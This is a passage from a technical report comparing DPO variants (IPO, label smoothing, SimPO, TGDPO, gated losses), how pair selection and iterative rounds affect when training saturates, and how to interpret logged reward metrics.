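| Truncated squared | −2(1 − u) below u = 1 | 1 | 10 | no push |
| cDPO | σ(u) − 0.9 | 2.2 | 22 | pulls back by at most 0.1 |
| rDPO | −(1 − σ(u)) − 0.125 | never | never | – |
| Tie model, tied pair | σ(u + α) − σ(α − u) | 0 | 0 | pulls back by less than 1 |

*Up to a constant factor of 1/β².

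A stopping margin matters only if the run is long enough to reach it. In the earlier example with plain gradient descent, DPO reached u = 2.2 after about 80 steps at β = 0.1 but would have needed about 8,200 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 would mainly slow training's approach to a margin it barely reached.

### The tail of the loss and the strength of regularisation

Tang and colleagues argue that the tail of f, its shape at large u, determines how strongly a loss ties the policy to the reference model at a given β. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses always slope downward, so training keeps increasing the margin while the gradient shrinks. The hinge and truncated squared losses become flat, and the squared loss turns upward, which keeps Δ small.

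Near u = 0 the losses look more alike. Tang and colleagues expand f to second order:

f(βΔ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βΔ + ½f″(0)β²Δ².

The term in Δ pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one, and the term in Δ² penalises movement away from the reference model on the pairs in the data. Every smooth loss in the family therefore starts out resembling IPO. For DPO, the approximation is log 2 − u/2 + u²/8, which is lowest at u = 2, or Δ = 20 at β = 0.1. IPO has the same target if its β is a quarter of DPO's. The approximation fails at u = 2, so DPO itself doesn't stop there.

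The clearest demonstrations use bandit problems, where the policy chooses among a few fixed responses without a prompt. In the earlier three-response test, DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength β. Azar and colleagues ran IPO on the same ranked labels, with the same optimiser and number of steps, and found that a larger β kept the policy closer to the uniform reference model.

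IPO has a target margin of 1/(2β) for each of A over B, B over C and A over C, but the first two margins must add up to the third. Its loss is lowest when the margins of A over B and B over C are two-thirds of the target and the margin of A over C is four-thirds of it. With β = 1, the policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. With β = 0.1, it gives A a probability of 0.96, so a policy with finite margins can still be nearly deterministic.

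Tang and colleagues repeated the test with six losses at β = 1. Policies trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all converged to the top response, while those trained with the squared, truncated squared and hinge losses stayed closer to the reference model, which is consistent with the argument about tails.

Two further tests by Azar and colleagues are less convincing. In one, they report that DPO drove the probability of a response that never won to zero, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. But the dataset printed in their paper contains only two preferences, A over B and B over A. Training on these with either loss would leave a uniform policy unchanged, so they presumably used different data.

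The other test had four responses with known preference probabilities, some of which formed a cycle. At β = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response, which beat each of the others 75% of the time. DPO chose the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to its 99% win rate over the second. But if judges compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by total wins. The fourth response has 2.25 expected wins in three comparisons and the first has 1.49, so DPO's exact optimum also favors the fourth. DPO's reported choice must therefore come from how they sampled the pairs or trained the policy.

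### Tang and colleagues' language experiments

Tang and colleagues tested whether the tail matters for language models by training them to summarise text. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model and treated its judgements as the truth. They used it to relabel a public dataset of summary comparisons, then trained policies on the new labels with each of the six losses, a range of β values and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000, they measured each policy's KL divergence from its starting point and its win rate against a strong fixed policy.

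For every loss, including those with a finite target, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, which is overoptimisation. The curves of win rate against KL were similar for all six losses, with peaks of about the same height at about the same KL. With a suitable β and number of steps, any of the losses could reach about the same trade-off.

The best β depended on the loss. Judged by each setting's 90th-percentile win rate, the squared and truncated squared losses did best at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. At large β, the squared and truncated squared losses had the lowest KL, followed by the hinge loss. The exponential loss has the same expansion as the squared loss near u = 0, but its tail keeps sloping downward. Its KL was similar to DPO's, which supports the claim that the tail matters more than the shape near zero.

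At small β, the losses hardly differed in KL. In a second experiment, which used the original human labels and a PaLM 2 model as judge, nearly every loss did best at β between 0.1 and 1, and head-to-head comparisons at β = 0.1 were roughly even. So the tail affects how strongly a given β regularises, but the effect is small enough that other features of the task can hide it.

### Why a finite margin doesn't bound the KL divergence

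IPO's target limits the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but the KL divergence depends on every response the policy might write. Jiang and colleagues conclude that IPO, like DPO, doesn't properly enforce the KL penalty.

Azar and colleagues give an example of the problem in their appendix. The reference model gives three responses equal probability, but the data contain comparisons of only the first two. Suppose the first always wins and β = 1, so the target is Δ = 0.5 and the first response should be 1.65 times as likely as the second. The policy (0.415, 0.252, 0.333) meets this target, with a KL divergence of 0.02. So does (0.016, 0.010, 0.974), with a KL divergence of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.10. The loss is the same for both, although the second policy almost always produces a response that no judge has seen.

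Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but only if the data cover every response the reference model can produce, which no text dataset comes close to doing.

The best reply is that limiting Δ² on the dataset's pairs should also limit the KL divergence early in training, if the dataset's responses resemble what the policy writes. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence points in the same direction as the gradient of the average Δ² over pairs drawn from the current policy. The Δ² term in the expansion applies the same penalty to pairs drawn from the dataset. Both penalties are zero at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model.

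Their measurements partly support this. With a large β, the average of Δ²/2 and the KL rose together during IPO training, from about 0.03 to 3 and from about 0.3 to 30 respectively. With a small β, the policy moved further and the relationship weakened. A finite margin therefore limits drift most reliably when it is small, but is least reliable when the policy moves far enough for a limit to be necessary.

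A more direct remedy is to add a term that covers other responses. Jiang and colleagues' method, Maximum Preference Optimization, drops the reference model and adds the log-likelihood of the data used to train that model, which penalises the policy for assigning less probability to ordinary text. The method needs access to that data and penalises changes in the policy only on the examples in it.

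### When a loss drops a pair completely

Losses such as the hinge give a pair no gradient once it passes the target margin. This lets training focus on harder pairs, but it may also remove useful information. Yao and colleagues tested several such losses by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs. Their Margin-σ loss subtracts a threshold δ from the DPO loss and sets negative results to zero. With δ = 0.1, for example, a pair's gradient becomes zero once u reaches 2.25. They also apply a little label smoothing.

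A GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each model's answers to 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Loss | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with hinge loss | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin-σ | 31.1% | 13.9% |

Margin-σ did worse than both DPO and no preference training. Yao and colleagues suggest that small models depend on easy pairs to learn basic patterns, and that Margin-σ removes these pairs too early. They add that once a pair passes the threshold, the model can't refine how strongly it prefers one response.

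The first explanation is doubtful, because a pair loses its gradient only after the model has fitted it. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, so none has dropped out at that point unless δ is very high. The hinge loss also drops pairs, yet it did about as well as DPO. Having a cut-off may matter less than where it is set. Yao and colleagues observed with a related hinge loss that most examples never reached the cut-off at β = 0.1. At β of 1 or more, so many passed it that training stalled after a few iterations.

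These differences are small. Each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the researchers did little tuning of their new losses. The results are a reason to track how many pairs still have a gradient, but they don't rule out cut-offs. Yao and colleagues propose raising δ gradually from zero or replacing the sharp cut-off with a smooth one. *SLIME* (2026) multiplies a hinge by a sigmoid, so that the gradient shrinks before the loss reaches zero.

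### IPO and DPO under equal tuning

Comparing losses at a single β mostly shows which loss suits that β. Even for DPO alone, Mahadik and colleagues found that performance depends strongly on β and the learning rate. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) therefore tuned each of eight losses separately, usually over at least six values of β and several learning rates.

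The tuned versions of DPO and IPO performed almost identically. On summaries of Reddit posts, a GPT-4o judge gave DPO a win rate of 91.2% and IPO 91.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks, which need no judge, DPO averaged 30.2% and IPO 30.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged 32.8% and IPO 32.3%.

The best values of β were far apart, however:

| Model and task | Best β, DPO | Best β, IPO | IPO's target Δ |
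|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.005 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |

IPO's best β was two to ten times lower than DPO's, as expected from the argument about tails. These low values give surprisingly large target margins. At Δ = 150, about the largest average held-out margin in Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, an IPO pair with a target of 500 would still have 70% of its starting slope. If margins in the chat runs were similar, the best IPO models never got near the target, where the loss stops increasing the margin, so their success is not evidence that stopping at a finite margin helps.

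Large targets also fit the advice in *Mind the Gap* (2026) to set the margin in a logistic loss as high as possible while keeping optimisation stable. That advice comes from a bound on learning error and doesn't account for how far the policy drifts.

Whether a loss compared responses mattered more than whether it had a finite target. Losses that depend on the gap between two responses' scores beat losses that score each response separately, both on chat with Llama 8B and Mistral 7B and on mathematics with Qwen 14B. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the separate losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down. They didn't test KTO, but it also scores responses separately, so it is probably best for data that don't come in pairs.

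They didn't test cDPO either, so the case for label smoothing rests more on its mathematics than on a fair comparison. Label smoothing is easy to try because it adds only one setting to an existing DPO run. It also leaves early training nearly unchanged, since with ε = 0.1 the initial slope falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Switching to IPO requires a new search over β. A quarter of the β that worked for DPO is a reasonable starting point, because the two losses then match near zero margin and the ratio is within the range that Gorbatovski and colleagues found.

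## Making training saturate earlier or later

IPO and label smoothing give the margin a finite target, but developers can also keep the logistic loss and change when training fades. The pair weight is 1 − σ(z), where z is the input to the sigmoid. In standard DPO, z is the scaled margin u = βΔ, and the weight falls to 0.018 at z = 4. Some methods change how z depends on the policy, and therefore how far the policy has to move before z reaches 4. Others change the starting value of z by changing the pairs or the reference model.

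"Later" can mean at a larger margin or after more training steps, and a method can achieve one without the other.

### A target margin inside the sigmoid

The simplest change is to subtract a constant γ from u, which gives the loss −log σ(u − γ) and the pair weight 1 − σ(u − γ). With γ = 2, the weight at u = 4 rises from 0.018 to 0.119, and the weight at the start of training rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Once u is well above γ, subtracting γ multiplies the weight by about e^γ, which is 7.4 for γ = 2.

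The higher weight also makes the margin grow faster. Under plain gradient descent, the growth law for one pair becomes

u + e^(u−γ) = ct + e^(−γ).

| | γ = 0 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ct needed to reach u = 4 | 57.6 | 11.3 |
| ct needed for the weight to fall to 0.018 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| u when the weight is 0.018 | 4 | 6 |

The pair with the offset saturates after almost the same number of steps, but at a larger margin. At β = 0.1, Δ is 60 instead of 40 at saturation, so an offset mainly makes the policy move further in about the same number of steps.

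An offset also exaggerates the preference when judges disagree. If 80% of them prefer the first response, the best margin under standard DPO is u = 1.39, which corresponds to a fitted preference probability of 0.80. With an offset of γ = 2, the best margin is u = 3.11, which corresponds to a probability of 0.96. For a pair with a single label, the best margin is infinite with or without the offset.

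The best-known loss with an offset is SimPO (simple preference optimisation). Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give its z as

(β/L_c) log π(y_c|x) − (β/L_r) log π(y_r|x) − γ,

where L_c and L_r are the token counts of the chosen and rejected responses. SimPO has no reference model, so pairs don't all start with the same weight. A pair starts with a lower weight if the model already finds the chosen response more probable per token.

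In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned SimPO on five combinations of model and data, and chose β between 2.5 and 20 and γ between 0.5 and 3. The pair weight is 0.5 when the gap in average log-probability per token equals γ/β. In their settings, γ/β ranged from 0.1 to 0.56, so the weight fell to 0.5 when the chosen response's tokens were between 1.1 and 1.75 times as probable, on geometric average, as the rejected one's.

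Two related methods vary the offset by pair. DPO with an offset (ODPO) uses a larger offset when the judge's scores for the two responses are further apart, which restores some of the information about preference strength that ordinary preference pairs leave out. α-DPO starts from a common γ and adjusts it according to how far the policy has already separated the pair relative to the reference model.

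Comparisons between SimPO and DPO don't isolate the effect of the offset γ, because SimPO also normalises by length and drops the reference model. The results are also mixed. On AlpacaEval 2, Zhu and colleagues found that SimPO scored 1.9 to 6.0 points lower than DPO in four settings that started from instruction-tuned models. When they started from a model with no earlier preference training, SimPO scored 16.4% and DPO 9.9%. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, report 66.1% for SimPO and 62.8% for DPO. A fair test of γ would add it to standard DPO and retune β.

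### Token weights that speed up training

Standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response with equal weight. TGDPO gives some tokens more weight, using an earlier DPO model as a guide. Write ℓ_t for the log of the policy's probability of token t over the reference model's, and d_t for the same log-ratio in the earlier DPO model. TGDPO then puts

z = β [Σ f_t ℓ_t over the chosen response − Σ f_t ℓ_t over the rejected response]

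into the sigmoid. The token weight f_t is 1 + αβ′d_t in the chosen response and 1 − αβ′d_t in the rejected one, where β′ is the β of the earlier run and α sets the strength of the guidance. If the earlier model raised the probability of a token in the chosen response, that token gets a weight above 1. So does a token in the rejected response whose probability the earlier model lowered. With α = 0, the loss is standard DPO.

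Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when training continues until the loss is flat, using Llama3-8B-Instruct and preference labels from the PairRM model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, without the length correction, and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts.

| Run | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| DPO, usual settings | 41.7% | 30.4% |
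| DPO, trained to convergence | 30.7% | 17.9% |
| SimPO, usual settings | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| SimPO, trained to convergence | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| TGDPO, α = 0.5, end of epoch 1 | 43.9% | 34.3% |
| TGDPO, α = 1, step 60 | 42.5% | 33.9% |
| TGDPO, α = 2, step 50 | 43.3% | 34.3% |

Training to convergence eliminated DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and ruined the SimPO model. TGDPO's loss flattened without such damage, and it flattened sooner with a larger α. However, the result for α = 0.5 comes from an ordinary one-epoch run. It shows that a good TGDPO model can have a flat loss, but not that the model would stay good after much more training.

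Part of the contrast with DPO comes from β. The TGDPO run used β = 0.1 and the DPO baseline used β = 0.01, so the same Δ gave a z about ten times as large in TGDPO. Zhu and colleagues remark that DPO's loss barely falls at its best settings, as expected with a low β. A fair comparison of the loss curves would include DPO at β = 0.1. The DPO model they trained at that setting scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2, so the higher β doesn't explain TGDPO's better answers.

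The token weights can also inflate z. Multiplying out the formula gives

z = β [Δ + αβ′ Σ d_t ℓ_t],

where the sum now covers the tokens of both responses. The extra term is positive whenever the policy moves in the same direction as the earlier DPO model, and then the pair saturates at a smaller Δ. But with the published settings, this effect is tiny. Suppose the two responses have 400 tokens in total, and both models have moved every token by 0.5 in the direction that widens the margin. Then Δ is 200 and the sum is 100. With β′ = 0.01 and α = 2, the extra term is 2, so the weights inflate z by 1%. With α = 0.5, they inflate it by 0.25%.

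Differences this small can't explain why one run converged by step 50 and another took a whole epoch, or why there was a gain of 9 points over DPO at the same β, where the two losses are almost identical. The code may scale the token rewards differently from the printed formula. Until someone settles this, TGDPO's speed is an experimental result without a clear mechanism.

The step counts also leave out the earlier DPO run. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts, so an epoch takes roughly 480 steps at a batch size of 128. One epoch of DPO followed by 50 steps of TGDPO is slightly more training than DPO alone. TGDPO saves time only for developers who already have a DPO model that can supply the token rewards.

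The derivation also has a gap. DPO's partition function cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. TGDPO has one partition function for every token position, and these don't cancel because the two responses contain different text. They leave a constant δ for each pair, which belongs inside the sigmoid. Zhu and colleagues drop δ, which can change the best-fitting policy because, across a dataset, δ works like the offset γ and changes each pair's weight relative to the others. They argue that the sigmoid is increasing, so a constant doesn't change which direction raises the preference probability, but this justifies dropping δ only when there is a single pair.

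Ji and Wan's method, TLRS-DPO, adds a term outside the sigmoid to penalise tokens in the rejected response that the policy has made unusually probable compared with the reference model. The pair weight doesn't multiply this term, so the penalty can still act after the pair has saturated. Ji and Wan report that training converged in about 15% fewer steps than with DPO, but they don't define convergence, so this is weak evidence about saturation.

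### Damping the push on the rejected response

Much of the growth in a DPO margin can come from the rejected response losing probability. Once that response is already very improbable, lowering it further teaches the model little, yet it still raises u and so weakens the push on the chosen response. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, propose a loss, Gate-DPO, that discounts this part of the margin:

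−log σ(β[r_c − g r_r]).

Here r_c and r_r are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the current probabilities of the rejected response's tokens, but no gradient flows through it. In one version, g = σ(50(s − 0.1)), where s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.08 at s = 0.05. In the other version, s is the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and the threshold is 0.005 instead of 0.1, so the gate never falls below 0.44.

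This example again uses the pair in which the chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 18, with β = 0.1. The pushes in the table omit the common factor β.

| Gate g | z | Push on the chosen response | Push on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard DPO) | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.406 | 0.041 |

A gate of g = 0.5 doubles the push on the chosen response but leaves the push on the rejected one almost unchanged, because the pair's higher weight offsets the gate. Only a much lower gate substantially reduces the push on the rejected response. The pair still saturates eventually, since g never reaches zero, but the rejected response's log-probability has to fall roughly 1/g times as far first.

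Mouiche and Bahi measured saturation by averaging β(1 − σ(z)) over held-out pairs and recording how much that average fell over the first 4,500 training examples.

| Model and dataset | DPO | Gate on mean probability | Gate on 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, HH-RLHF | 43.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-0.5B, HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
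| LLaMA-7B, HH-RLHF | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Pythia-410M, UltraFeedback | 63.0% | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-0.5B, UltraFeedback | 67.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 21.2% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.0% | 6.5% | 14.3% |

Gating slowed the decline in seven of the eight settings. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where DPO had hardly saturated and the percentile gate nearly tripled the decline. Some of the slowdown comes from how the decline is measured, because a gate below 1 lowers z for any pair whose rejected response has lost probability. The experiment also shows that the policy didn't change enough in other ways to cancel this effect.

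The drawback is a smaller margin. For Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, the gap between chosen and rejected log-probabilities grew by 14.5 under DPO and by 8.5 to 8.9 with the gates. Mouiche and Bahi regard the smaller margin as healthy because the chosen responses gained probability instead of losing it. It is less certain whether the answers improve. In 32 comparisons on UltraFeedback, judge models preferred the gated versions 52.0% to 68.7% of the time, but all 32 used the same 30 prompts. With so few prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 9 percentage points.

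### Choosing pairs by the size of the gap

Developers can also change how soon training saturates by choosing different pairs, without changing the loss. The quality gap between the two responses doesn't affect a pair's weight at the start, but it matters later. If the rejected responses share an obvious fault, many pairs push the model in the same direction, so their margins grow together and saturate early. If both responses are good and the differences are subtle, the model has less to learn from, so the margins probably grow more slowly.

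The advice on gaps looks contradictory because it refers to two different measurements. The explicit margin is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. The implicit margin is the difference between the policy's own implicit rewards, or the size of u. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it best to train on pairs with a large explicit margin, and others that favoured a small implicit margin. A pair can meet both criteria, but a pair with two large margins meets only the first.

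Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested the implicit margin as a way to choose preference pairs. They gave Llama-3-8B a first round of DPO, sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions and picked one of the 28 possible pairs for each instruction. PairRM then labelled the selected pairs. Training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on random pairs, and the largest margins worked worst. In another test, they ranked the pairs across the whole dataset and found that adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model worse.

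Yang and colleagues suggest that the large-margin pairs made the model overfit to cases it was already confident about. Another possible cause is the way the loss weights pairs. When they chose the largest margin for each instruction, the policy's ranking agreed with PairRM's on only 63% of the pairs. If u were 2 on those pairs and −2 on the other 37%, the pairs where the rankings disagreed would carry 81% of the total weight, so training would mostly consist of reversing the policy's confident choices. PairRM was probably wrong about some of those pairs. Small-margin pairs avoid this problem because their weights are all close to 0.5.

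Huang and colleagues combine the two measurements into a score they call alignment potential:

explicit margin − size of the implicit margin.

A high score means the reward model scores the two answers very differently and the policy has not yet learned that difference. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 points while the policy favoured the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and rank this mislabelled pair among the most valuable. Subtracting the absolute value of the policy's margin instead gives 0.7, below the average of 1.3. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores did better than models trained on pairs selected by either margin alone.

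The score depends on β because the implicit margin does. With a very small β, the score ranks pairs almost entirely by the reward model, and with a very large β, almost entirely by the policy. If the policy is still a copy of the reference model, every implicit margin is zero and the score adds no information beyond the explicit margin.

The size of the gap may matter less than how good the chosen response is. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume, like Pukdee and colleagues, that chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is then proportional to

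π_ref × (π_w/π_l)^(1/β).

With β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the optimal policy is π_w, so DPO can at best reproduce the distribution of chosen responses. A smaller β amplifies the differences between the chosen and rejected distributions. At β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, before rescaling.

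In their experiments, changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the chosen ones stayed the same. Improving the chosen responses helped consistently, even when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed constant. This may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether large or moderate gaps are best, since methods that widen the gap often do so by finding a better chosen response. Pairing good responses with much worse ones probably makes training saturate sooner without teaching the model much more.

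### What the convergence-rate theorems assume

Theorems about samplers ask how quickly DPO converges when developers control which responses the judges compare. They mostly concern preferences that are uncertain, so that the best margin is finite. If a share p of judges prefers the first response, the growth law for one pair becomes

du/dt = c(p − σ(u)).

Near the best margin, the remaining error shrinks exponentially at rate cp(1 − p). This rate is 0.16c for p = 0.8 and 0.0099c for p = 0.99, so the error shrinks about sixteen times more slowly at p = 0.99.

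Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) prove in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* that drawing pairs uniformly gives linear convergence, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, for example from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025. A sampler that adapts to the scores gives quadratic convergence, in which each step roughly squares the error, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. This sampler draws pairs with large score differences more often, which compensates for the sigmoid being flatter at those differences.

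These rates hold for a small, idealised problem in which every response has its own parameter, the Bradley-Terry model is true and the gradient is exact. Chen and colleagues point out that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum for some losses doesn't depend on the sampler, so the sampler affects only the speed. When preferences don't fit the model, the sampler can also change the policy that training approaches. An ordinary dataset with one label per pair has no finite optimum, so neither rate applies.

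Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyze a single gradient step in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If responses don't affect one another, a response gains probability when it wins more often than the policy predicts and loses probability when it wins less often. The change is proportional to the difference between its actual and predicted win rates and to how often it appears in the data, so the probability of a response that never appears doesn't change.

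One model for studying better sampling represents a prompt as a vector x and the correct response as a number, w*·x. The policy draws its answers from a normal distribution around w·x. Best-of-K sampling draws K answers, keeps the one closest to the correct number and compares it with another random answer. When the policy's average answer is far from the correct number, the best of K lies well away from a typical answer, which allows a larger gradient.

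When the policy's average is near the correct answer, best-of-K pairs give a lower bound on the gradient than random pairs do. The bound depends on the average distance between the two answers, measured in standard deviations of the policy. This distance is 1.13 for two random answers, although Kim and colleagues print half that value. For a random answer and the best of very many, it is only 0.80 if the policy's average is correct. Best-of-K raises the bound only when the average is off by about one standard deviation or more, so it should help most early in training.

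Kim and colleagues also tried the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, replacing the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples according to a reward model. The resulting policy beat standard DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. After another round with new samples, it won 58.6%, but it had also had more training. The experiment is stronger evidence for using better chosen responses than for any particular convergence rate.

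### Renewing the reference model and the pairs

Iterative DPO divides training into rounds. Between rounds, developers can replace the reference model with the current policy, collect new pairs from the current policy, or do both.

Replacing the reference model with the current policy returns Δ to zero on every pair, so the loss jumps back to 0.693 and every weight to 0.5, although the policy hasn't changed. Repeating this during training makes a pair's total Δ from the original model grow roughly linearly instead of logarithmically. Under the growth law, a single run takes ct = 57.6 to bring a pair to u = 4. If developers renew the reference each time u reaches 2, each round takes only ct = 8.4, so the same amount of training covers nearly seven rounds. At β = 0.1, the pair's total Δ is then about 137, compared with 40 in the single run.

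It also weakens the tie to the original model. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, every round multiplies the policy's probabilities by e^(r/β). After T rounds, the result matches one round with β divided by T, so five rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.02.

In Kim and colleagues' model with numerical answers, the repeated rounds converge to the correct response. With β = 2 and a starting variance of 1, the error after t rounds is 1/(1 + t) of its initial value. The policy's variance shrinks by the same factor, so its answers become less varied. This is desirable when there is one correct number, but usually not when many different answers are good.

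New pairs can delay saturation even if the reference model stays fixed. Yang and colleagues kept the original reference throughout and collected new labels in each round. When they chose the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, the model continued to improve over several rounds. Random pairs brought little or no further gain. They also found it better to spend more of the labelling budget in the early rounds. The effect also depends on which responses in the pairs are new. Pan and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses if only the rejected responses are new.

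Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate from round to round, and Chen and colleagues work out when this happens. In their loop, the reference model is a mixture of the original and the current policy, with a share m for the current one. A share q of the new responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. Under IPO, with three responses that beat one another in a cycle with probability p, the policy never settles if

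m² + (p − 0.5)²q²/(3β²) > 1.

They write β for what this report calls 1/β. With p = 0.8, β = 0.1 and all responses from the current policy, the second term alone is 3, so the policy oscillates even with a fixed reference. Taking half the responses from the fixed source reduces that term to 0.75, and the loop is stable near the balanced policy if the reference is fixed. With m = 0.6, the total is 1.11 and the oscillation returns. With a fully renewed reference (m = 1), the loop is unstable for any positive q.

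If the judges' preferences instead follow a clear ranking and the reference is fully renewed, the top response eventually gets all the probability. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy still nearly collapses when q/(β(1 − m)) is large. Raising m from 0 to 0.9 increases this ratio as much as dividing β by ten. Drawing some responses from a more varied source doesn't remove the tendency to collapse.

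Chen and colleagues checked these results on preference probabilities built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. They ran the loop for 3,000 rounds on 118 sets of four responses with cyclic preferences and 4,924 sets with a clear ranking. Larger values of m and q/β produced stronger oscillations in the cyclic sets and more concentrated policies in the ranked ones. However, the cycles came partly from the construction, which compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality such as helpfulness. Each policy was also just four probabilities that reached their optimum in every round. A language model trained for two or three short rounds moves much less, so the analysis shows a risk in long loops but doesn't predict what happens in short ones.

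### Means of moving the saturation point

| Means | Effect on saturation | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin γ | at a larger margin, after about as many steps | exaggerates preferences when judges disagree |
| Token weights (TGDPO) | earlier in the reported runs | needs an earlier DPO run; mechanism unclear |
| Gate on the rejected response | later, if DPO would otherwise saturate quickly | smaller margins; a threshold to tune |
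| Pairs with small implicit margins | later | requires the policy to score candidate pairs before labelling |
| Much worse rejected responses | probably earlier | little gain in quality |
| Best-of-K sampling | probably faster progress far from the optimum, slower near it | needs K samples and a reward model |
| New pairs, fixed reference | later | new labels in every round |
| New reference model | starts again from a weight of 0.5 | weaker tie to the original model; possible oscillation or collapse |
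| β and learning rate | higher β: at a smaller Δ; higher learning rate: after fewer steps | β also scales the gradient, which matters less under Adam |

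## Reading the training curves

A pair can look fully learned even when its chosen response has become much less likely. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −100. After training, the policy gives the chosen response −110 and the rejected one −150. The log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 10 and that of the rejected one by 50, so Δ = 40. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 4, the fitted preference probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.018. Yet the policy is about 22,000 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response.

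Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists four reward metrics that the library logs during training. For this pair, they and the loss would be:

| Logged quantity | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.018 | which response moved |
| rewards/accuracies (share of pairs with a positive margin) | 1 | the size of the margin |
| rewards/margins | 4.0 | which response moved |
| rewards/chosen | −1.0 | β is already included, so the log-probability fell by 10 |
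| rewards/rejected | −5.0 | which responses gained the lost probability |

The negative chosen reward is the only warning that the chosen response has become less likely, and the factor β makes the drop look small. However, this drop doesn't prove harm. Over a 200-token response, a drop of 10 in log-probability makes each token only about 5% less probable on average, and the policy may be wording the same answer differently. Checking this requires knowing which responses became more likely, but these metrics cover only the two responses in the pair.

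### What the averages hide

The share of pairs with a positive margin gives every pair the same weight, however small its margin. If one update raised every margin from 0 to 0.001, the share would be 100%, although the policy would have barely changed.

The mean margin can hide wrongly ranked pairs, because large positive margins can offset negative ones. Suppose 900 pairs have a margin of u = 5 and 100 have u = −5. The mean margin is 4, but the average loss is 0.51, compared with 0.018 if every pair had u = 4. A loss far above −log σ(mean margin) therefore means that the margins vary widely, and a histogram will show whether a group of them is negative.

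The average loss can't be lower than −log σ(mean margin), because the loss curve is convex. This gives a quick test of the logging code. The sample output in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* has a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322, a margin of 0.0021 and a loss of 0.6838. A mean margin of 0.0021 would require a loss of at least 0.6921. The two rewards differ by about 0.021, which fits the loss, so the code probably multiplied the margin by β = 0.1 a second time.

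Even a correctly logged margin can be a poor guide to ability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a study by Pollanen in which the margin correlated at −0.91 with a Llama model's reasoning on logic tasks across values of β.

### Gradient entanglement

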